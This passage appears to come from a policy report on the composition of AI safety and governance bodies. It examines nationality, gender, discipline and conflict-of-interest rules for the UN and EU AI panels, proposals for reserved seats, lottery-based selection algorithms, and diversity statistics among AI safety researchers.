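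Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov of Russia, a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank. Ukraine's representative said this raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so a government that objected to one had to accept the whole list, vote against it or abstain.

The resolution requires candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members to keep doing so throughout their term. But it does not oblige the UN to publish these disclosures. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) found no declarations of individual members' interests in the panel's first report or the documents on its organisation. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended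 creating the panel.

Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps its own confidential and has a standing committee review them. Either system would give someone other than the person who appointed a member a chance to spot a problem.

### The EU panel

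The EU's scientific panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel in June 2026, the most the regulation allows.

The national rule covers 30 countries: the EU's 27 members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. These three are members of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) that take part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). Each of the 30 countries should have one to three nationals on the panel, and at least four-fifths of the seats must go to nationals of these countries. On a panel of 60, the minimum of one per country can therefore fill 30 seats, and people from other countries can hold at most 12.

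The minimum has two exceptions. The Commission may leave a country out if no applicant from it meets the criteria, or if including one would prevent the panel from covering the expertise it needs. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, wanted the Commission to use these exceptions. He wrote that national governments had been able to press for quotas because the regulation needed their approval. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready to assess the most advanced models, and thought the Commission should look for the best specialists wherever they came from.

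The following count of the 60 names and nationalities published on the European Commission's website partly tests this objection.

| Members' nationality | Members | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU member states | 47 | One to three each, with exceptions |
| Iceland and Norway | 2 | One to three each, with exceptions |
| Liechtenstein | 0 | One to three, with exceptions |
| All other countries | 11 | At most 12 in total |

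Every EU country has at least one member, including Malta and Cyprus, and seven have the maximum of three: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden. The Commission evidently judged that it had a suitable applicant from each member state. Zenner might reply that a suitable applicant is not necessarily the best one available. Testing that would require comparing the members with the rejected applicants, who are not on the list.

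Of the 11 members from outside the EEA, two each come from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. Switzerland is included because it belongs to EFTA but not to the EEA. Only two of the 11, the members from Egypt and China, come from Africa, Asia or Latin America, so the Global South is almost absent. A European majority makes sense on a panel that helps enforce European law, but people all over the world use the models it assesses. The rule allowed only one more member from outside the EEA, though the Commission could have divided the 12 places differently.

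The gender rule is weaker than the national one. The Commission must ensure gender balance "to the extent possible", and must prefer the underrepresented gender when choosing between two equally qualified candidates. This preference will seldom decide a seat if assessors mark applicants out of 100, because few will tie, but it could decide many seats if they sort applicants into only three grades. To check whether the Commission had followed the rule, outsiders would need to see the marks of both successful and unsuccessful applicants.

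These rules also apply only to the panel as a whole. For each task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It chooses them in consultation with the panel's chair, based on factors such as expertise, availability, conflicts of interest and security. No national or gender rule applies to these three people, so although the EU panel's members come from 37 countries, people from one or two countries could still do much of its work.

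A formal alert to the AI Office about a dangerous model needs a simple majority, or 31 of the 60 members. A rapporteur who wants the Commission to demand information from a company needs the support of a third of the members, or 20. The 11 members from outside the EU and EEA could not reach either threshold on their own.

### Looser tests of balance

The EU Advisory Forum represents organisations rather than countries. *Article 67* of the AI Act requires its membership to be "a balanced selection of stakeholders", including industry, start-ups, smaller firms, civil society and academia. Membership must also be balanced between commercial and non-commercial interests. Five bodies have permanent places: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, and three European standards organisations.

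The Commission chose the Advisory Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applications. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 who represent registered non-profits, or about a fifth, and argues that this falls short of the balance the Act requires. ECNL, a non-profit that works on civil society law, has a seat on the Forum. Its count does not prove a breach, because universities are also non-commercial and the Act doesn't give civil society a fixed share.

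Slow appointments can also reduce members' influence. According to ECNL, the Commission took nine months after applications closed to finish choosing the Forum's members. In the meantime, EU officials worked on guidelines for high-risk AI systems without the Forum's advice.

According to the UK government's July 2025 notice on the *International AI Safety Report*, the report's advisory panel is nominated by the governments of the 30 countries invited to the 2023 Bletchley summit, along with the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were each entitled to one nominee, as were China and the United States. This is more equal than most international bodies, but Britain determined which countries could take part when it chose whom to invite to the summit.

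The notice sets no standard for gender, discipline or independence. The nominees in July 2025 included professors from Brazil and India, a Sony executive from Japan and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. Many others were officials. An official can speak for a government's concerns but may poorly represent citizens whom that government harms with AI, for example through police surveillance.

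In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most committees of outsiders that advise the president or federal agencies, on AI or any other subject. Their membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee performs. This is closer to substantive than to descriptive representation, because a committee of engineers from twelve states might fail the test if they all worked for companies that sold the same product. However, points of view are harder to count than nationalities, and federal courts have disagreed about whether judges can enforce the requirement.

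NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. It recommends that their decisions about AI risks be informed by a team that is diverse in ways such as demographics, disciplines and experience. The recommendation comes under a heading on workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change from the framework.

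On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the framework for public comment, called the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0. The Action Plan's instruction clearly covers the old heading and probably the mention of demographics, but NIST could follow it and still recommend teams that mix disciplines and experience. The framework never imposed a legal duty, so the change would not remove one in either case.

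### What nationality conceals

The UN and EU panels rely on nationality more than on any other characteristic, but many experts move abroad. In *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, Kherroubi Garcia (2026) counted the UN panel's members by nationality and then by where they are based.

| Place | Members by nationality | Members by where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 9 |
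| United Kingdom | 1 | 4 |
| Canada | 1 | 2 |
| Austria | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |

More than half of the members are based in Europe or North America. Nine are based in the United States despite the cap of two per nationality, because most of them are counted under other nationalities. A separate cap of two per affiliation, regardless of nationality, partly limits this concentration, and the panel has reached it twice. The United Nations' *Panel Members* shows that the members from Senegal and Latvia both teach at Princeton, while the member from Egypt and one of the two Germans are both at ETH Zurich.

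Members from different countries may also have trained in similar places. The member from Mexico has a doctorate from Tulane University in New Orleans, the South Korean from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the Latvian from Stanford and the Cabo Verdean from University College London. Four nationalities can therefore represent fewer than four academic traditions, although these degrees don't make the four members think alike.

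Location is an imperfect measure too. Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso is a professor in Luxembourg, but he co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia works in Kenya, so he counts as African by either measure, but he runs a laboratory there for Microsoft. Kherroubi Garcia argues that people who move abroad keep their identities and gain experience from living in more than one place. That is a fair reply to anyone who would dismiss them as unrepresentative, but it is less convincing if a geographic rule is meant to bring in people who currently live with a country's power cuts, courts or schools.

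Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion* further objects that the UN's AI panel includes internationally mobile individuals but not their countries' institutions. Its author saw the same pattern at the International Atomic Energy Agency, where senior officials came from developing countries with little scientific capacity of their own. Composition rules can't solve that problem, because appointing a Senegalese professor who works at Princeton doesn't fund laboratories in Senegal.

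Nationality can also hide ties to companies. Oweke counts four members of the UN panel whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. The UN's list includes people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, who count as Ethiopian, French, German and Italian under the nationality cap. The resolution requires members to disclose such ties but doesn't bar people who have them.

The EU regulation would bar all four while they kept those jobs. Its panel members may not work for a company that provides AI systems, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission must also publish members' CVs and declarations of interests. Rules this strict can exclude some of the best researchers, many of whom, as Zenner points out, have some link to industry, such as a research grant or a contract to test a model for weaknesses. He would accept some members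 with such links if enough others had none and the panel was impartial as a group.

Rules on discipline are less precise than rules on nationality. The UN resolution calls for an interdisciplinary perspective without naming any disciplines. Kherroubi Garcia found that the membership leaned clearly towards computer science and engineering, with two members from physics and one each from philosophy, environmental science, psychology, English, law and medicine. A rule capping any one discipline at half the seats would be as easy to write as the cap on nationality, but officials would have to decide how to classify someone trained in both computing and economics.

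Each rule also applies to one panel at a time, so the same expert can sit on several. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and belongs to the EU panel. Balaraman Ravindran, a member of the UN panel, was also India's nominee to the *International AI Safety Report*'s advisory panel in July 2025. Overlap can help panels avoid repeating each other's work, but it also means that three panels that are each diverse by their own rules may provide fewer independent judgements than their combined membership suggests.

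None of the UN or EU texts reserves a seat for lived experience. The UN selects people for "outstanding expertise in artificial intelligence and related fields", and the European Commission's call for the scientific panel required a PhD or equivalent experience. The EU regulation also recognises expertise in fundamental rights and equality. A lawyer who had studied biased hiring software could qualify on that basis, but having been wrongly rejected by the software would not be enough to qualify a job applicant.

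People without a seat on either panel could still be heard. The chair of the EU panel may have the secretariat organise a hearing with stakeholders if at least three members ask for one. The secretariat must then publish the hearing's participants and conclusions. The UN panel may consult outside experts informally. Both arrangements count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. Proposals for stronger rules would give affected people seats.

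## Proposals for required seats, and how quotas are filled

Most demands for seats on AI safety bodies come from developing countries, social scientists, and people harmed by AI and their advocates. Few of these demands are for strict quotas. Many of the people making them would accept a chance to be heard, and some would prefer their own institution to a seat on an existing one.

### Seats by country

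Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, argue that Africans have had little influence over how the world governs AI safety. They cite an index that covered 41 African countries and recorded any work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11. Kenya was the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes.

They propose a policy based on human rights, an African AI Safety Institute, public education about AI, an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum with a mandate of at least ten years. They also want "meaningful inclusion of affected communities" in decisions about AI, but none of the five points reserves seats for Africans on existing panels. Their plan is close to Táíwò's advice to build new rooms. An African institute could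 choose its own tests, while a few Africans on an international panel would have to persuade everyone else, but companies and foreign governments could ignore the institute's findings. The two routes are compatible, and Tegawendé Bissyandé, who co-wrote the paper, now sits on the UN panel.

The Group of 77 (G77), the bloc of developing countries that Oweke represented, wanted formal power over the UN panel. Its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), delivered on 19 February, proposed modelling the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Government representatives would form a plenary, and member states would elect a leadership bureau "based on equitable geographical representation". Independent scientists would do the research in working groups. In March the G77 rejected the idea of a selection committee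 because governments would elect the bureau themselves.

CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a compromise that appeared in May, a 20-member appointment committee with half its members nominated by governments and half appointed by the Secretary-General. The final version drops that committee too and has the Secretary-General propose the whole list. The G77 joined the consensus in August but warned other countries not to mistake its flexibility for a willingness to compromise on its main priorities.

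The best argument for the G77's plan is that governments may treat scientific findings as irrelevant if the scientists work in complete isolation from them, as Oweke writes, although Oweke adds that too much government involvement can damage the findings' credibility. But citizens do not necessarily gain power when their governments do. Global Partners Digital (2025), which campaigns for human rights in technology policy, objected that the G77's position left little room for anyone other than states.

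### Seats by discipline

Social scientists have mostly asked for inclusion without specifying a number of seats. *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise* (Oduro and Kneese, 2024) makes much the same sociotechnical case as Lazar and Nelson, and argues that government work on AI needs the humanities and social sciences. In September 2024, university and civil society leaders made a similar case to staff of the US AI Safety Institute, at a session that Alondra Nelson moderated. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) summarises their advice.

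Participants wanted anthropologists and linguists to help design tests of AI models, partly because a model's poor grasp of nuance in some languages could make it easier for users to get around its safeguards. The summary also suggests reconsidering who counts as an AI "expert" and including people who work on surveillance or on the extraction of minerals and data. The institute was consulting participants and had no duty to act on their suggestions. The session's rules kept speakers anonymous, so outsiders can't trace whose advice the institute took.

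One meeting may achieve little. Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025), in *Troubling translation*, conclude from two case studies that social research gets into AI policy through meaningful relationships, and that rewriting it in language officials understand is not enough. This supports required seats, because they guarantee repeated contact, though lending a sociologist to a testing team for a year might work as well.

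*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) set out a more detailed plan from Oxford while the UN was still negotiating. It proposed a council of 40 governments, a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government, and four working groups of 15 to 20 specialists each. Up to three people in a working group could have ties to industry or civil society. The groups would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on society, access to it, and its use in sustainable development. Dividing the groups by topic would be an easy way to get a mix of disciplines without a quota, because a group on sustainable development would need more than machine-learning engineers.

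Morse and colleagues also wanted two advisory councils, one for industry and one for civil society. Each would comment on drafts of the annual report and could add a footnote to it, but only if all the council's members agreed, so a single member could block a footnote. Any government could add a footnote of dissent on its own, and two-thirds of the 40 governments, or 27, could change the text.

The *Addictive Design Act* (2026), a proposed US law from the office of Representative Becca Balint, comes closest to a true disciplinary quota. It would create a federal task force on chatbot features that may harm young people's mental health. Members would include one researcher who studies chatbots' effects on young people, one who studies chatbot design, two psychologists or clinical social workers, and one psychiatrist. These seats are for people who study or treat the harm, not people who have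 experienced it. The members would elect their own head. According to Balint's office, supporters include the American Psychiatric Association and the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention.

### Seats for the people AI has harmed

Young (2025) argues in *Participatory AI?* that participation should begin with the people most likely to be harmed because of their identity, job or income. She accepts that they will not represent everyone, but expects them to suggest specific changes that protect other people too. She is wary of random samples of the public, which may drown out those with the most at stake. She also notes that such samples often discuss AI very abstractly. Meta and Stanford, for example, polled participants from around the world on whether people should have romantic relationships with chatbots.

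Young's approach works best for harms that have already happened. A safety body can find people wrongly denied benefits by an algorithm, but nobody has yet lived through an engineered pandemic that a chatbot helped start. Almost everyone is a potential victim of risks like that, so a random sample seems a reasonable way to consult them.

Suicide prevention has gone further than most areas in involving people with lived experience. Anthropic works with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which is convening clinicians, researchers and people who have coped with suicidal thoughts to advise on how Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, should respond. A Lived Experience Advisory Board at a Massachusetts medical school is the first-named author of *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention and Mental Health Support* (Harris, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), whose recommendations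 include building breaks into long conversations and offering support to users who ask about methods of suicide. Families have also organised, and a Brookings (2026) event on AI companions introduced the EdSAFE AI Alliance as a partner of more than 400 families with a relative harmed by AI.

OpenAI's council on wellbeing shows how much a panel's expertise depends on who chooses its members. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* reports that none of the council's eight experts specialised in suicide prevention, although more than forty experts had called for such specialists the month before. No rule required OpenAI to consider their request when it chose the members.

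| Proposal or practice | What participants would get | Is it mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| Segun and colleagues | A new institute and a yearly forum | No, it is advice to governments and funders |
| G77 | Seats and votes for governments; seats for scientists | It would have been, if the UN had agreed |
| US institute's listening session | Consultation | No |
| Morse and colleagues | Votes for governments; a few seats for experts with outside ties; consultation for two councils | It would have been, if the UN had agreed |
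| Addictive Design Act | Seats for named professions, with a vote on who leads | Yes, if it becomes law |
| Young | Priority in consultation, and ideally a share of the decision | No |
| Anthropic's suicide-prevention work | Consultation | No |
| Harris and colleagues | Authorship of the advice | No, developers may ignore it |

The proposals in this table would guarantee a vote only to governments and professionals. People with lived experience have so far gained the right to advise, mostly from organisations that could withdraw it.

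### How a lottery fills quotas

A safety body that adopts quotas still has to choose individuals to fill them. Citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public meet to discuss a policy question, choose their members by sortition, a lottery that usually has quotas so that the panel resembles the population. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the two usual stages. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, of whom typically 2% to 5% respond. A computer then draws the panel from these volunteers. Quotas matter because some groups, such as graduates, volunteer more readily than others.

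Suppose organisers invite 1,000 men and 1,000 women to apply for ten seats, and 80 men and 20 women volunteer. A plain lottery would give each volunteer a 10% chance and would produce, on average, a panel of eight men and two women. If the rules require five of each, then:

- each man's chance is 5/80, or 6.25%
- each woman's chance is 5/20, or 25%

Invited men and women have the same chance of a seat, since five of the 1,000 invited from each group end up on the panel. This is true even though a woman who volunteers is four times as likely to get a seat as a man who does, which may seem unfair to the men.

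If quotas cover only one characteristic, the organisers can hold two separate draws. Filling a real assembly is harder because each person counts towards several quotas at once, such as age, education and region. A typical medium-sized assembly has 20 to 30 quotas, according to *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026). Older software picked members one at a time and tried to avoid choices that would break a quota later. It usually found a valid panel but gave some volunteers almost no chance of a seat. In one assembly with 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, the average chance was 6.4%, but the volunteer least likely to be chosen had a chance of at most 0.03%.

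Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, LEXIMIN, compares whole panels instead of adding people one by one:

1. It finds some panels that meet every quota.
2. It works out how likely each panel should be to win, so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of a seat has as high a chance as possible.
3. It looks for another valid panel that would raise that lowest chance further, adds it and recalculates.
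4. When no other panel would help, it raises the second-lowest chance in the same way, and so on.
5. It draws one panel at random, using the probabilities it has calculated.

In the assembly with 1,727 volunteers, LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer to 2.6%. Across ten real assemblies, the lowest chance was between 26% and 65% of the average chance. In the example with 80 men and 20 women, LEXIMIN could not raise the men's chance above 6.25%, because 80 men share five seats.

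A lottery can also be unusually transparent. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers prepared 1,000 valid panels, numbered them from 000 to 999, and drew three digits from lottery machines during a live broadcast. Each volunteer could see how many of the 1,000 panels included them.

De Azevedo and Gölz point out that LEXIMIN spreads its probabilities over only a few panels, so some volunteers may nearly always or never appear together. Their alternative gives every valid panel the same chance, as if the organisers drew names at random, discarded any panel that broke a quota and tried again. A faster version of this procedure worked on 78 of 86 real cases. The alternative makes individual volunteers' chances less equal than LEXIMIN does, so organisers have to decide which kind of fairness they prefer.

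### When quotas collide

Quotas that are easy to meet separately can be impossible to meet together. Suppose the ten-seat panel must have five men, five women and at least six people from the Global South. Twenty of the 80 male volunteers come from the Global South, but none of the 20 women do. The gender and regional quotas could each be met alone, but no panel can meet both, because at least six members would have to be men from the Global South and only five seats are for men.

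If one of the 20 women does come from the Global South, a valid panel exists, but it must include her and five men from the Global South. She is certain to get a seat, and no algorithm can give the 60 men from elsewhere any chance of one under these quotas. Lowering the requirement from six people to five would free one seat for those 60 men and give each a chance of about 1.7%. A small change in one quota can therefore matter more than the choice of algorithm.

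This happened in one of the ten assemblies that Flanigan and colleagues studied, which had 825 volunteers for 75 seats and exact targets that no panel could satisfy. The organisers had ranked the targets by importance, so the researchers relaxed the least important one by as little as possible. Safety bodies with several quotas would be wise to agree on such a ranking in advance. Otherwise, whoever fills the seats will already know which candidates would benefit when they decide whether nationality matters more than gender.

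When there are many quotas, it may not be obvious that they conflict. Deciding whether any panel can meet them all is NP-hard, even with only three characteristics, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Quotas for combinations of traits are harder still. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) notes that their number can grow exponentially. Two genders, five world regions and four groups of disciplines make 40 combinations, as many as there are seats on the UN panel. Also distinguishing members with and without lived experience of AI harms would double that to 80.

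A few demographic quotas may not be enough to give a panel a representative range of opinions. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) treated 1,151 survey respondents in Britain as a pool of volunteers and repeatedly drew panels from it. Panels with demographic quotas matched the pool's range of concern about climate change no better than panels drawn completely at random. Adding a quota for political party barely helped, and only a quota for climate concern itself made a substantial difference.

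The study was about climate change, and opinions on AI may depend more on nationality or profession. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a geographic quota will produce a panel with varied views on AI risk. A body that wants some members who fear extinction and others who worry more about biased lending may have to ask candidates what they think.

Asking candidates about themselves also causes problems, because they can lie. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) describes how organisers ask volunteers to report their own characteristics. Suppose the 80 volunteers had no lived experience of AI harm and the 20 did. If one of the 80 falsely claimed such experience, their chance of selection would rise from 6.25% to about 24% (5/21). An organiser can check a passport more easily than a claim that a hiring algorithm rejected someone unfairly.

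### Why expert panels are different

Appointment gives officials more control than a lottery does. They can invite a woman from the Global South if none has applied, and they can consider whether candidates' skills complement each other, which would be hard to write into a quota. But because quotas leave most of the choice open, officials can also fill every reserved seat with people who agree with them. A lottery prevents this if the organisers invite people fairly. Applicants for the UN panel also could not work out their chances of being chosen, whereas volunteers in Michigan could.

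A lottery suits questions of value better than questions that need technical training, but it can be combined with expert review. Reviewers could first decide which applicants were competent, then draw the panel from that group by lot, with quotas for region and gender. This would reduce officials' power to reward allies. However, some of the best candidates would lose their places to others who were merely competent, and reviewers could still exclude people by how they set the standard of competence.

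### Skills, pay, token seats and speed

Critics of geographic quotas worry that some countries have too few qualified people. The UN panel drew far more applicants than it had seats, which suggests that interest is not the problem, although applying doesn't prove competence. In March 2025 the G77 asked for fellowships or training programmes, citing the IPCC's scholarships as a precedent. Training is a sensible remedy, but its graduates will be ready only for later panels. They will also need equipment. Segun and colleagues write that Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, so its researchers struggle to run large tests on advanced models.

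Widening the definition of expertise would help sooner. A linguist who speaks Oromo is already qualified to judge whether a chatbot's safeguards work in that language, even if she has never trained a model.

The time that panels require is a harder problem. Morse and colleagues proposed that the expert committee meet monthly and the working groups every two weeks, and they expected the workload to drive some members away. A professor usually draws a salary while attending such meetings, but a delivery rider loses a day's wages. Participants in the US listening session suggested incentives for civil society groups to respond when governments ask about AI harms. In April 2026 the G77 asked for travel support so that representatives of developing countries could take part in the UN's forum on AI governance. Travel support doesn't replace lost wages, so people with hourly jobs would also need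 a fee, preferably not from a company whose products they are judging.

Unpaid members are also more likely to drop out, and if the only member from a group leaves, the panel no longer meets its quota for that group. In *Alternates, Assemble!*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) study how to choose substitutes in advance so that a panel can still meet its quotas when members leave.

Members who stay may still have little influence. Paired seats, which put at least two people from a group on a panel, partly address Mansbridge's worry about lone representatives. According to *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*, the committee that set the agenda for France's citizens' convention on climate had two seats for citizens, alongside two co-chairs and 13 people from think tanks, unions, businesses and universities. The other 15 members could easily outvote the two citizens, and different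 citizens took the seats at each session, so each new pair had to learn the job.

The last objection is that broad panels are too slow for a technology that changes every few months. Oweke notes that the IPCC takes six or seven years to complete an assessment, while the UN's AI panel must report every year. The IPCC is slow mainly because it reviews its drafts at length and governments must approve the summaries, not because its scientists come from many countries. Slowness is therefore a serious objection to the G77's plan for a plenary of governments, but a weak one to a nationality quota. Morse and colleagues proposed saving time by letting two-thirds of governments approve a report, whereas the IPCC requires consensus.

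Lotteries are slow because inviting thousands of people and waiting for replies takes a long time. The calculation is much faster. LEXIMIN took 67 minutes on a 2017 laptop for the largest of the ten pools, and no more than seven for any of the others. A standing panel avoids repeating the invitations for each new question. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* gives the example of the Citizens Council at Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which provides continuing advice on health policy. An AI institute with a similar council could consult it within days of receiving a new model, though members would still need time to learn what the model can do.

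## Who works in AI safety: the available counts

The case for composition rules rests on the premise that the people who now set priorities are too alike, but AI safety has no census that could confirm this. The available figures come from company reports, staff photographs, online surveys and fellowship applications, and each covers a different group. In most of them, women make up between a tenth and a third. Few cover race, and almost none cover nationality or disability.

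### AI as a whole

In 2019, West and colleagues collected figures from several sources for the AI Now Institute that describe the whole AI industry, not AI safety specifically.

| Group | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at 21 leading AI conferences | 18% women | Element AI, a research firm |
| AI professors | More than 80% men | The 2018 AI Index |
| AI research staff at Facebook | 15% women | The company's website |
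| AI research staff at Google | 10% women | The company's website |
| All Google employees | 2.5% Black | The company's diversity report |
| All Facebook employees | 4% Black | The company's diversity report |
| All Microsoft employees | 4% Black | The company's website |

The last three rows include everyone from engineers to sales staff, so they don't show how many Black people worked on AI. The closest thing to a count was a recollection by Timnit Gebru, co-founder of Black in AI, who said she was one of six Black people among the 8,500 who attended the main machine-learning conference in 2016.

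West and colleagues warned that companies can make their diversity figures look better by choosing how to define race, gender and job roles. One researcher found that Google's report covered only 80% of its full-time workforce, which inflated the shares of women and people of colour. American companies give the government a standard form counting their employees by race, gender and job category, but they rarely publish it.

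West and colleagues also distrusted a higher estimate from the World Economic Forum, which put women at 22% of AI professionals in 2018. It was based on LinkedIn users who listed AI skills, with gender guessed from first names. According to newer LinkedIn figures in World Economic Forum (2025), women were 29.4% of users who listed AI engineering skills in 2025, up from 23.5% in 2018. The two figures for 2018 differ, so the Forum's data or method must have changed, and comparing the old 22% with the new 29.4% would exaggerate the rise.

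Hiring data are less favourable for women. WomenTech Network's *Women in AI Statistics 2026* (2026) cites LinkedIn research that found women were 26% of people hired into AI jobs in the United States in 2025, compared with 50% of those hired into other jobs. Women were 18% of people hired as a "Member of Technical Staff", a title that several leading AI laboratories give to their researchers and engineers.

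Company boards matter for priority setting because they can overrule the executives who write safety frameworks. Fortune (2025) described a study of 140 of the best-funded AI companies headquartered in California. Women held 15% of the seats on private companies' boards, and more than 40% of those boards had no women. These figures don't separate out the few companies that build the most advanced models.

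### Photographs and questionnaires

An audit in February 2020 came closer to AI safety by covering 21 organisations and programmes associated with longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a major moral priority. Many longtermists work on AI because they think it could cause human extinction. The sample also included groups with wider aims, such as the careers charity 80,000 Hours, so it was not a count of AI safety staff.

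The auditor looked up the 459 people on these organisations' team pages and classed each as white or a person of colour. People of colour made up 14% of the total, 25% of support roles, such as operations and administration, and 4% of leadership roles. The core staff was entirely white at 10 of the 21 organisations.

Nine of the 15 fellows in Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship, which explicitly aimed to improve diversity, were people of colour. They made up about a quarter of all the people of colour in the core staff, so this one programme had a large effect on these results. People of colour held 20% of core posts at university research centres and 3% at independent charities.

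The auditor judged race mainly from photographs, occasionally with a quick web search. This method takes little effort and needs nobody's cooperation, but it misses people whose appearance doesn't match how they identify. It also puts Chinese, Nigerian and Mexican researchers in a single category, so an organisation with several Asian staff and no Black staff would look diverse. A few mistakes would barely change the 14% figure, which is based on 65 people, but they could change the leadership figure considerably because so few leaders were people of colour.

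The 14% figure was close to the 15% of UK university faculty who were people of colour, but far below the share of students at top American computer science programmes, where people of colour were often the majority. The American comparison is fairer for an AI laboratory in San Francisco than for a philosophy institute in Oxford.

Questionnaires let people report their own demographics, so researchers don't have to guess them. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Roughly nine men responded for every woman, and most respondents were under 30. About 55% called themselves politically progressive to some extent, and only four people called themselves conservative.

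Berg and colleagues at the company AE Studio recruited almost everyone by posting on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI. They promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. Their respondents included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. But researchers who don't read LessWrong had little chance of taking part. If those researchers are more often women, the true ratio of men to women is lower than nine to one. The sample contained only about a dozen women, too few for firm conclusions about how their views differ from men's.

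Many AI safety researchers come from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Its 2024 community survey had 2,078 respondents. Of those who gave their gender, 68.8% were men, 26.3% were women and the rest were non-binary or described themselves another way. Three-quarters of respondents were white. 20% of men were pursuing a research career, compared with 14% of women, so men probably make up a larger share of the movement's researchers than of its members. The survey's organisers caution that nobody knows the movement's true composition, so they can't check whether their respondents are typical.

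### Who applies to MATS, and who gets in

Fellowship applications avoid some of these problems, because everyone who wants a place has to fill in the form. MATS, one of the largest AI safety fellowships, matches about 120 fellows with about 100 research mentors in each cohort. The newest figures come from *MATS fellow selection — cross-part analysis* (2026), a website with 31 short studies of MATS applicants. Its study *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives results by gender for the four cohorts up to summer 2026. The shares of women below are calculated from that study's counts.

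| Cohort | Applicants with known gender | Women's share | Women who passed | Men who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 517 | 24% | 14 of 126 (11.1%) | 31 of 377 (8.2%) |
| 8 | 845 | 27% | 12 of 228 (5.3%) | 42 of 597 (7.0%) |
| 9 | 700 | 29% | 21 of 205 (10.2%) | 45 of 484 (9.3%) |
| 10 | 1,373 | 31% | 30 of 430 (7.0%) | 76 of 918 (8.3%) |

Applicants pass if they meet the mentors' standard, although the study had to use a substitute measure for cohorts 7 and 8. Non-binary applicants make up the rest of each total. Each cohort had between 11 and 25 of them, of whom at most two passed.

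Women's share of applicants rose in every cohort, but the table starts at a low point. MATS had earlier reported 4.6 male applicants for every woman in winter 2023–24 and 2.6 in summer 2024, or 18% and 28% women. Most of the increase therefore came between those two cohorts, before cohort 7, and the share has grown by only about three percentage points since.

The pass rates are harder to interpret. In cohort 10, 7.0% of the women passed, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.9% to 9.8%. The interval accounts for chance, since the number of women who pass would vary a little each time even if their underlying chance of passing stayed the same. If researchers repeated the process many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the underlying rate. The men's interval, 6.7% to 10.2%, is narrower because more than twice as many men applied.

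In the effective altruism survey, women's share fell from 29.3% in 2022 to 26.3% in 2024. The intervals for the two years overlap slightly, but that doesn't rule out a real difference. The 95% interval for the fall itself runs from about 0.5 to 5.5 percentage points, which excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. However, the movement's gender balance may not have changed. About 40% fewer people answered the gender question in 2024, and women may have been more likely to skip the survey that year.

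Men's pass rate in MATS cohort 10 was 1.3 percentage points higher than women's. At the men's rate, about 36 women would have passed instead of 30. The interval for the gap runs from 1.7 points in women's favour to 4.3 points in men's, which is consistent with no gap but also with a substantial disadvantage for women.

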